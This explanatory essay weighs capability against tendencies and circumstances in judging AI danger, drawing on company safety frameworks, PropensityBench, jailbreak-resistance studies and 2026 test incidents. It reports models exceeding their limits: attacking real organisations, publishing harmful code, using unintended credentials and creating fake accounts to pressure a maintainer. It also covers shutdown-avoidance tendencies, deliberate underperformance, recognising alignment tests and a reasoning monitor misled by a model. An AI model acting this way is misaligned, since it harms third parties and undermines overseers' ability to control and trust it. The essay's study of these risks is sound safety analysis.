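Until someone runs such tests, poor judgment seems the better explanation in the research tasks, mainly because of the models' preference for their own work. If so, instructing them to make more attempts would only partly help. But that preference might itself be a habit that a different prompt, or a separate copy of the model acting as a critic, could correct.

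Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. These first-try charts are firm evidence of capacity, regardless of why the models did badly elsewhere.

### From a lower bound to an upper bound

Successes like the chart show that the model can do at least this much under conditions somebody has actually created. Evidence for an upper limit has to come from failures, and a failure is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to bring out the ability if the model had it.

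Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, and tries a method that would reveal the ability 60% of the time if the model had it. If the method fails, that chance falls to 29%. If three independent methods with the same detection rate all fail, it falls to 6%.

Methods are rarely so independent. Three prompts may all fail because the model treats the subject as forbidden, or because it has too few tokens to finish. Models can also underperform on purpose, which could make many methods fail at once. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that such a shared obstacle would hide the ability from every method. Three failures then leave a 14% chance that the model can do the task, and more failures of the same kind can't bring it below 9%. A fourth prompt is therefore less useful than a method that would get around the obstacle, such as further training.

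Failure is also better evidence of a limit when the system had ample resources. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. But the test covered only one invention, and the agents may not have used the computing time well. If they settled too early on their first idea, extra time would have done little to reveal what they could do.

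Evaluators could strengthen the case for an upper bound by first testing their methods on models whose abilities they know from other evidence. This would replace the assumed six in ten with a measured rate. They could also check that performance levels off when there is no time or step limit, and that further training improves it only slowly. Finally, they could give the model every fact and tool the task requires. If it still fails, they have ruled out several things that might have held it back.

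The firmest upper bounds on what a system can do come from limits that effort cannot overcome, because nobody has to estimate how hard the system tried. A rat that has never entered the maze cannot know the route, however hungry it is, and the adviser cannot press a button without an arm or a person to help. But these limits depend partly on the system's situation, and they last only until someone puts the rat in the maze or gives the adviser an arm.

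## The case for judging danger by capability

After testing a model, its developer has to decide how carefully to handle it. Many people who work on AI risk would base that decision mainly on what the model can do, even if it only prints answers or does nothing until asked. Suppose the worst button on the eight-button panel, the one worth 1, now floods the building. The idler and the adviser can both trace the wires, so either would be useful to anyone who wanted a flood, even though the idler has never flooded anything and the adviser can't press a button.

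### Harms that take skill

A system that cannot design a virus will not design one, however hostile it is and whoever is using it. The chance that a system deliberately causes a harm can't exceed the chance that it is able to cause it. An evaluator who is 95% sure that a model lacks the ability can therefore put the risk of deliberate harm at 5% or less without knowing anything about the model's tendencies.

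Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, relies partly on this reasoning. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is only plausible, this argument can be fairly simple and depend heavily on what the systems are unable to do. The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

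The 5% limit no longer applies once a model probably has the ability, and it covers only harms that take skill. The random presser can't trace wires, but it still floods the building one time in eight. Luck matters less when a harm requires many correct choices. If flooding the building meant pressing the right button on each of ten such panels, a random presser would succeed about once in a billion attempts. Incapacity is therefore much better protection against an engineered virus than against a careless accident.

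Some harms don't depend on any one system's skill at causing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes *systemic* risks, such as mass unemployment or people losing abilities they leave to machines. These can arise from how a whole society uses AI, even if no single system behaves badly.

### Use can rise faster than capacity

Training a more capable model usually takes months, while a new prompt or tool can change what an existing model does within minutes. The ordinary idler leaves the panel to chance, but after a single request it gets the 8 every time. An assessment of what the idler could do would still be correct after that request, while one based on its earlier behavior would be out of date.

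*LLMs as a planning overhang* applies this reasoning to the whole field. It argues that language models that can plan but do not act are not a threat to humanity's existence, but would speed things up once capable agents arrive. It considers the possible conclusion that researchers should develop agents faster and planners more slowly, so that less unused planning ability is available to the first powerful agents. But this would also bring forward whatever dangers the agents pose.

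Theft can remove a developer's control over how people use a model. Someone who steals the *weights*, the numbers that a model learned in training, can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further. Harding and Sharadin noted that a little further training can undo a model's refusals. A safeguard that works on the developer's service may therefore be useless against a thief, who still gets the model's full capacity.

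However, a model doesn't always use more of its capacity when someone wants it to. In the block-stacking study, Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed far below its estimated capacity even when encouraged. Capacity can also change quickly as models grow, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities among the limitations of its risk assessment. But a developer who releases a model can't know which methods other people will find for getting more out of it, so it is safer to plan for the model to use more of its capacity than anyone has yet gotten it to use.

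### A user can supply the motive

Grey and Segerie separate misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. In misuse, the system may work as its designers planned, and the harmful intent comes from a person. Grey and Segerie warn that one motivated person with AI could do what previously took a team of experts. Like Barry's CIA officer choosing whom to bribe, such a person needs to know what the system could do if persuaded.

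A model that nearly always refuses may still not stop such people. Suppose a million people use the adviser and ten of them want to flood the building. The adviser refuses to name the flood button 99% of the time. If each of the ten asks once, there is about a 10% chance that anyone gets an answer. If each asks 100 times and every attempt is independent, each has a 63% chance, so about six of them get an answer.

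The calculation assumes that only the refusals stand in their way. A company that noticed the repeated requests could close the accounts, and a separate filter could block the answers. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. A user also needs things the model cannot provide, such as materials and a laboratory. A model without harmful goals can still be dangerous because people may misuse it, but how dangerous it is also depends on these other barriers.

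### Can a printed plan be dangerous?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could recommend actions without taking them, and would be far safer as a result. He called such a system a *tool*. A tool calculates which action would score highest and describes it to the user, while an *agent* makes the same calculation and then takes the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can reject it, and the program's scoring doesn't reward tricking the driver into accepting. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, quotes Karnofsky's argument at length.

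In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how much this difference matters. Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down. Yudkowsky replied that this limit did not obviously make the system safer. If a superintelligence designed microscopic machines that could be built from DNA instructions, he saw no obvious difference between the system sending the instructions to a laboratory itself and a person retyping them into an email.

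Yudkowsky also described a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but if its builders' deaths would lead to more paperclips, its outputs may kill them. He argued that this danger is a fact about the world, and that any strong enough search for ways to make paperclips could run into it.

Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, restated the argument in terms of the plan itself. A start-up plan that would make its owner rich almost every time, whatever obstacles arose, would need ways to notice problems and get around them, perhaps including ways to find and exploit competitors' psychological weaknesses. Such a plan would push events towards a particular result no matter who or what had written it, and that result might not be the one its reader wanted.

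The argument applies only to plans that are hard to find. Yudkowsky remarked that he could easily build a safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" The program is safe because Richard still has to do all the difficult work. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* likewise argues that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, although people look for it in the AI that decides or acts.

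Ngo answered that a system can reason about how to reach a goal without choosing its own words to reach one, as when it says what someone should do in an imaginary situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could exist and might be somewhat safer. But he said that someone could describe the real world to it as though it were imaginary, and that one more line of code could make it carry out its plans.

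Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design such tiny machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators.

A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* helps explain what Ngo's distinction would protect against. It describes a medical program that gets rid of a disease by printing a diagnosis so frightening that the patient dies. The commenter regards this as an agent's behavior, because a tool would tend to decide what to answer separately from how to present it.

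If a person at the panel wants the 8, an adviser that chooses its answers for their accuracy will name the right button, but one that chooses them for their effect and aims to cause a flood will name the flood button. Someone who can't trace the wires can't tell these advisers apart before pressing. The driver in Karnofsky's example is safer because drivers can often recognize a bad route. Tools therefore offer less protection as their plans become harder for people to check.

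### Does skill bring agency with it?

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a very intelligent system would remain a tool. Ngo thought that AI could far surpass people at proving theorems without having goals in the outside world. In his view, evolution gave humans strong motives for seeking power, but training on mathematics would not do the same for a machine. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He thought such a system was possible in principle, but that ordinary training would produce one that could drive both.

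He made a partial exception for mathematics, where he thought someone might be able to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent. Science seemed harder to separate from agency, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments.

Models such as GPT-6 Astra have since become very good at mathematics, which fits Ngo's expectation that great mathematical ability could come well before an attempt to take over the world. But Astra also works as an agent, so it is not an example of great ability without agency. It is not good evidence for Yudkowsky's view either, because developers deliberately train such models to act as agents.

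Gwern gives an economic reason to let AIs act without human approval. Having a person approve every action slows the process down. If approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human partner eventually became a source of mistakes, and by around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting these errors, some as simple as a misplaced click. People also check a tool's answers less carefully as they come to trust it, so having a human in the process does not guarantee safety.

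Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can learn to just answer questions when acting is useless, so it should do at least as well as a tool. This is a good reason to expect that some freedom to choose makes a system better, but a developer can let a system choose its training examples without letting it send emails or spend money.

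A tool may recommend that its user turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking a tool for the best plan given the user's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies want agents because their customers do.

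Developers have built agents on a large scale, much as Gwern expected. Karnofsky may still be right that a tool is safer than an equally capable agent, but people have strong incentives to turn tools into agents, so a developer can't rely on a capable tool staying a tool.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Several AI companies have built their safety frameworks around *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, arguing that if careful developers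 paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The July 2026 version has four thresholds:

| Area | What puts a system over the threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | It could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain them and use them | Filter requests, control access and protect the weights |
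| New chemical or biological weapons | It could replace a rare specialist on a well-funded team | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | People rely on it heavily, and it has enough access and skill that serious sabotage is plausible | Report on its capabilities, propensities and monitoring |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI automation doubles the pace of progress | Strengthen security, log critical work, assess alignment and get outside review |

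Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally increased effective computation ninefold each year, a doubled pace would increase it about 81-fold.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented new routes. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical capability requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level.

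The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions.

These frameworks judge danger by more than capability. Anthropic's sabotage threshold also depends on how much people rely on a system and what it has access to. Once the risk is harder to rule out, developers can cite restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. OpenAI considers its safeguards when it estimates the likelihood of severe harm. It also studies whether models deliberately underperform or undermine safeguards, which depends on their tendencies as well as their abilities.

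Companies also have to act before they are certain what a model can do. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. Anthropic (2026) had written in February, under an older version of its policy, that it was becoming harder to be confident that its models could not fully automate entry-level AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgments than the company would like.

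In November, Anthropic decided that it had met a different threshold, set in its newer policy, for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two judgments are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the decision was about where the company's research is heading. But a forecast like this is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

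### Why not measure risk directly?

A company could instead set a *risk threshold*, a limit on acceptable risk. For example, it might require that a model raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack above a certain size by no more than one percentage point. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

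Suppose a company estimates the expected harm from a model by multiplying the number of likely attackers, the chance that the model can help each one, the chance that its safeguards fail and the average damage. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could be 81 times too high or too low. But the company can give the model relevant tasks to test whether it can help an attacker.

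But choosing the right capability threshold still requires some idea of the other three figures. A precise test of ability therefore still leaves uncertainty about risk, because the threshold may be too high or too low. The list of thresholds may also be incomplete. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi criticizes OpenAI's framework for covering only specific, measurable threats that someone has already named.

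Judging danger by capability also depends on evaluators finding the capacities a model has. A developer who took a model's failure on a few tests as proof that it lacked a capacity could release a dangerous model without the necessary protections.

Even a perfect capability test would not always track harm closely. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models to similar users. One company's safeguards stop 99.9% of dangerous requests and the other's stop 90%, so the second company lets through 100 times as many, even though both models get the same test score. The frameworks address this by using capability to decide when a model needs protections and then assessing those protections separately. Once all the leading models have crossed a threshold, it can no longer show which are more dangerous.

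## The case for judging danger by tendencies and circumstances

A capability test gives the worker and the saboteur the same result on the panel where the worst button floods the building, because both can find that button. Left alone with the panel, the saboteur floods the building every time and the worker never does, because it uses the same skill to avoid that button.

Critics of judging danger mainly by capability accept that a system can't cause a harm that requires a skill it lacks. But they think that among systems with the skill, the dangerous ones differ from the safe ones mostly in what they tend to do and what their surroundings allow. These critics disagree about which of the two deserves more attention.

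### Capacity without an agent

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could provide everything people want from a superintelligence without anyone building a superintelligent agent. His alternative, *comprehensive AI services*, is a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. A service receives a task and a budget of time and computing power, returns a result and stops. The collection is comprehensive because one of its services is to develop new services. Drexler points out that AI research already consists of many separate tasks, so AI could speed up AI progress without any single system rewriting its own code.

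Planning can work the same way, with some systems proposing plans, others looking for faults in them, and people choosing. On the panel, eight services could each trace one wire and report the value at the end, while a ninth compares the reports and only a person presses the button. Together they can do whatever the worker can do, so a test of the whole arrangement's capacity would rate it as highly as the saboteur. But in Drexler's view, it lacks what makes the saboteur dangerous: a single system with both a goal for the outcome and the means to pursue it.

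Those who put capability first would reply that the arrangement finds the 1 as easily as the 8 for whoever controls it, so it gives no protection against misuse. Someone could also turn the nine services into an agent by connecting them to a robot arm with a short program. Drexler accepts that people can misuse services and will build agents for some purposes, but he argues that a world already equipped with powerful defensive services could cope with a badly behaved agent. This is plausible if the defenses are strong enough when the agent arrives, but his model doesn't guarantee that they will be.

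The services also have to stay separate. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents adopted a goal that one of them had passed on. Services that exchange only narrow results, such as the value at the end of a wire, have much less opportunity to spread a goal this way than agents that can send each other any message.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build a single highly intelligent system without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Michael Cohen, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the actions available to a system in its situation. They propose a *Scientist AI* that is highly intelligent but has as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible. One part generates theories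 to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system considers every plausible theory instead of settling on the best one, which should stop it from being overconfident when evidence is scarce.

One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. The agent suggests an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that it will cause harm, and other software blocks the action if that chance is above a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and part of the panel's wiring is hidden. Two theories fit the visible wires, one with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. The button the agent wants to press causes a flood only if the second theory is true. The estimated chance of a flood is therefore 10%, so the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would have allowed it.

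A guardrail has to understand an agent's plans, so it may need to be about as capable as the agent. Someone who wanted a flood could ask the guardrail how likely each of the eight buttons was to cause one, then press the one with the highest probability. The guardrail would need no goal of its own for this. Yudkowsky makes a similar point, that one more line of code can make a planner carry out its plans. A predictor that really had no goals would not try to persuade people to use it this way, but they might do so anyway. Bengio's proposal therefore protects much more against misalignment than against misuse.

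It is also uncertain whether training can produce an extremely capable predictor without goals. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2026 incidents all involved agents based on language models, so they do not test the idea, though such a guardrail should prevent failures of that kind.

### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less concerned with how a system works inside. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the debate should be about *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that a system can become more capable without becoming more powerful, because its power depends largely on what people let it control.

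They illustrate the importance of circumstances with a request for a persuasive email. A language model can't determine whether the email is for marketing or for *phishing*, which tricks people into giving away passwords, because the text may contain nothing harmful. They conclude that the best defenses are often outside the model, in email filters and web browsers. For AI agents they recommend familiar precautions such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. A lock on the flood button, for example, would stop both the saboteur and the random presser without anyone having to test them first.

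Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a reckless system would reach a position of great power. Companies tend to try a new system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so they would probably notice the recklessness early.

A defender of capability-first judgments can reply that this assumes people will keep the limits in place and systems will stay within them. The second assumption failed in one of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was mistakenly connected to the internet during a test, and it obtained accounts and used credentials that nobody had meant it to have. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of it. A company that saw the model behave well in everyday work might therefore have learned little about what it would do when a hard task went badly.

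But the same incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside controls are valuable. Anthropic believes it would not have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### How much autonomy people give to agents

Whether people will keep limits in place is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic studied how people used its agents, including Claude Code, which writes and runs software. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. By comparison, the evaluation organization METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

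The first figure is the time the agent worked, and the second is the time a person would need. An agent might do five hours of human work in much less time. Still, Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. A risk assessment based only on what the agents could do would have overstated how much they did unsupervised.

The gap was changing quickly, however. The longest stretches had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes. The increase was fairly smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thought better models were not the only cause. Users' growing trust may have been another. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, though they also interrupted it more often.

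Both sides can use this. Two users can give the same model very different amounts of freedom, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a developer that relied on users' caution in October would have had much less of it to rely on by January, which is a reason to plan for capacity that people have not yet used.

### Giving every model the same dangerous ability

An experimenter can test how much tendencies matter by giving models the same abilities and seeing what each does with them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) does this with simulated tools. A model that knows little about viruses can still call a tool described as altering one, so its choice reveals its tendency even if it lacks the skill.

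The study used 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and *self-proliferation*, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. Each scenario had six versions with different kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a financial loss or a threat to replace the model, for a total of 5,874. In every version, the model had a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool was safe, while the instructions prohibited the other and described the damage it would do.

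The safe tool never worked. Each time the model used it correctly, it received an error message and an explanation that the fault was in the system behind the tool. The model could keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool. If it held out, it received up to twelve messages of rising urgency from increasingly senior people. A scenario counted against the model if it used the harmful tool at any point.

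The researchers also gave the harmful tool a harmless name in some runs. A tool whose name had mentioned forcing an escalation of privileges, for instance, became one for enabling direct access to logs. Its function and the warning about it stayed the same. The table shows how often five of the twelve models used the harmful tool:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
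|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash seem equally safe. Under pressure, Gemini used the harmful tool more than six times as often as Claude. Giving the harmful tool a harmless name made little difference to Gemini but raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. Sehwag and colleagues infer that some models rely more on alarming words in a tool's name than on the tool's consequences. When the researchers asked whether the harmful tools were allowed, the models answered correctly more than 99% of the time on average. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain the results, and asking a model about the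 rules is a poor way to predict whether it will follow them.

### Is propensity independent of capability?

Sehwag and colleagues compared the models' use of harmful tools with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to its tendency to behave safely. The paper is inconsistent about whether higher-rated models used harmful tools slightly more or slightly less, but the relationship was weak in either case.

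Twelve models are too few to show that the two measures are independent. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, which includes fairly strong relationships in both directions. In addition, LMArena ratings measure how much people like a model's answers, not its skill at hacking or biology.

The finding shows that these models' ratings were poor predictors of their choices. This supports the critics, since a capability score would have left out most of what the experiment measured. But the finding doesn't show that capability is unimportant to danger, because the experimenters gave every model the dangerous ability in advance. Outside the experiment, a willing model that lacked the ability would usually fail.

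The simulation limits the results in other ways too. No harm could occur, and a model that suspected this might behave differently with a real tool. Using the harmful tool required no skill or preparation, whereas a real attack usually takes many steps, and the model might stop at any of them. The safe tool was also permanently broken, so the model could finish only by using the harmful one.

Repeated opportunities to use the harmful tool can also raise a model's score. If pressure had no effect and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept its initial 3.7% chance of using the tool at each of the thirteen levels of pressure, including none, it would have used the tool in about 39% of scenarios. It actually did so in 77.8%, which is too high for repetition alone to explain. For o3, the same calculation gives 25%, well above the 10.5% observed, so the extra opportunities alone could explain its higher score under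 pressure. However, models often used the harmful tool immediately after a new message arrived, in more than 90% of cases for some models, which suggests that the messages had an effect.

### Knowledge, refusals and a change of prompt

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied real abilities rather than supplied ones. They tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological subjects, separately measuring how much hazardous knowledge each model had, how well it resisted repeated attempts to bypass its safeguards, and how useful its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. When the more resistant models complied, their answers were no less useful than those of the less resistant models.

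Testing only knowledge would therefore have overstated the risk from the more resistant models. The few answers that came through could still help a determined user, and a test of refusals alone would have missed how much. Over the 41 months in which the studied models were released, knowledge increased in every model family, but resistance improved in only some. This makes capability hard to defend as a measure of the whole risk.

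Some of the resistance came from outside the models. For one model, the service returned nothing in up to 78.6% of cases, apparently because a filter had removed the answer. The scores are also better for ranking models than for judging absolute risk, because the language model that graded the answers scored them higher than three human experts did, by 24 points out of 100 for resistance and 18 for harmfulness.

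A tendency can also change much faster than an ability. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave open-weight Qwen3 models 76 written scenarios about behavior such as avoiding shutdown or escaping monitoring. A short addition to the prompt either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be open and accept human control. One model with 30 billion parameters proposed or endorsed such behavior in 81.69% of its answers with the first addition and 2.82% with the second.

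Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence that a more capable model need not be harder to control. The larger models also followed the second instruction slightly better than the smaller ones, although a difference of a few points means little with 76 scenarios. Those who judge danger by capability reply that whoever controls the prompt can make the same change in the opposite direction. When the weights are public, the developer no longer decides which addition a model receives, so its good behavior in the developer's tests offers little protection. The experiment scored only what the models wrote, and a model can much more easily write that it would avoid shutdown than actually avoid it.

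### Real targets during tests

In 2026, models had real opportunities to do harm during tests meant only to measure their skills. In September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, and they were told that they had no internet access. But a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and the safeguards that normally accompany Anthropic's released models were off.

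Three of the models had different ways of going wrong:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which some outside computers installed. It repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 first concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. It stopped its attack as soon as it realized that this was wrong.

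The internal model seems to combine equal capability with a better tendency, but its restraint may have been luck. When Anthropic reran it from points in the middle of the incident, it continued the attack in most cases. A single success or failure is weak evidence of what a model tends to do or is unable to do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations without permission. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*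 (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then replayed this case with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But even after 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. As in *PropensityBench*, a model that could correctly say what was wrong did not necessarily avoid doing it.

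### What the incidents support

To see whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
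|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

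The difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is the best evidence here for looking at tendencies. The rate fell by a factor of 200 between these successive versions, and it is hard to believe that the later one had lost the skill. In Anthropic's replication of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. A test of hacking ability would not have revealed either difference.

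GPT-5.5's results support judging danger by capability instead. It never tried to deliver harmful code, but mainly because something prevented it, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might have gone further. OpenAI's later models did go further, with the rate of attempts rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had also reported that Astra attacked without permission more often than the two earlier models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that harmful actions could become more common as models become more capable, unless developers correct the underlying tendencies.

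Astra's figure is harder to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model may attack more readily when its output indicates that it is treating nothing as real, so the simulation may overstate the danger. Anthropic's 30% figure has the same problem, since its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. However, the models had instructions about what was in bounds, and Mythos 5 had already described real people as simulated.

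When a model suspects a test of its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as people intend, the suspicion can have the opposite effect on its behavior. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models, which attacked less, mentioned it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better tendencies and how much from recognizing the test.

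Suppose a newer model would attack in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, but never when it suspected such a test. Its attack rate would fall to 1% only if it were suspicious in about 98% of runs. Suspicion therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the experiment can't rule that out, because the models may not write down every suspicion.

Models that recognize when they are being tested are a bigger problem for tests of tendencies than for tests of ability. A model that recognizes a hacking exam and does its best still shows its skill, but one that recognizes an alignment test and behaves well may not behave well elsewhere. If a model deliberately fails an ability test, further training may still bring out the skill. There is no comparable way to bring out bad behavior that a model shows only when it thinks the situation is real.

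The incidents also show how much circumstances matter. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. A separate monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. The effectiveness of some safeguards therefore depends on a model's tendencies, and a risk estimate that treated the two as independent would be too optimistic.

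### How policy documents combine the factors

Policy documents increasingly recommend assessing capabilities, tendencies and circumstances together. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at an April 2025 conference. It describes risk assessment as finding out how severe a possible harm is and how likely it is. Dangerous capabilities mainly affect how much harm a system could do, while propensities affect how likely it is to do it.

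This division is useful, but the two parts overlap because capability also affects likelihood. GPT-5.5 failed to deliver harmful code mainly because of practical obstacles, so greater skill could have made the same harm more likely without making it more severe. Song and colleagues also distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which can include filters and other components, so the same model can be part of both a safe system and a dangerous one.

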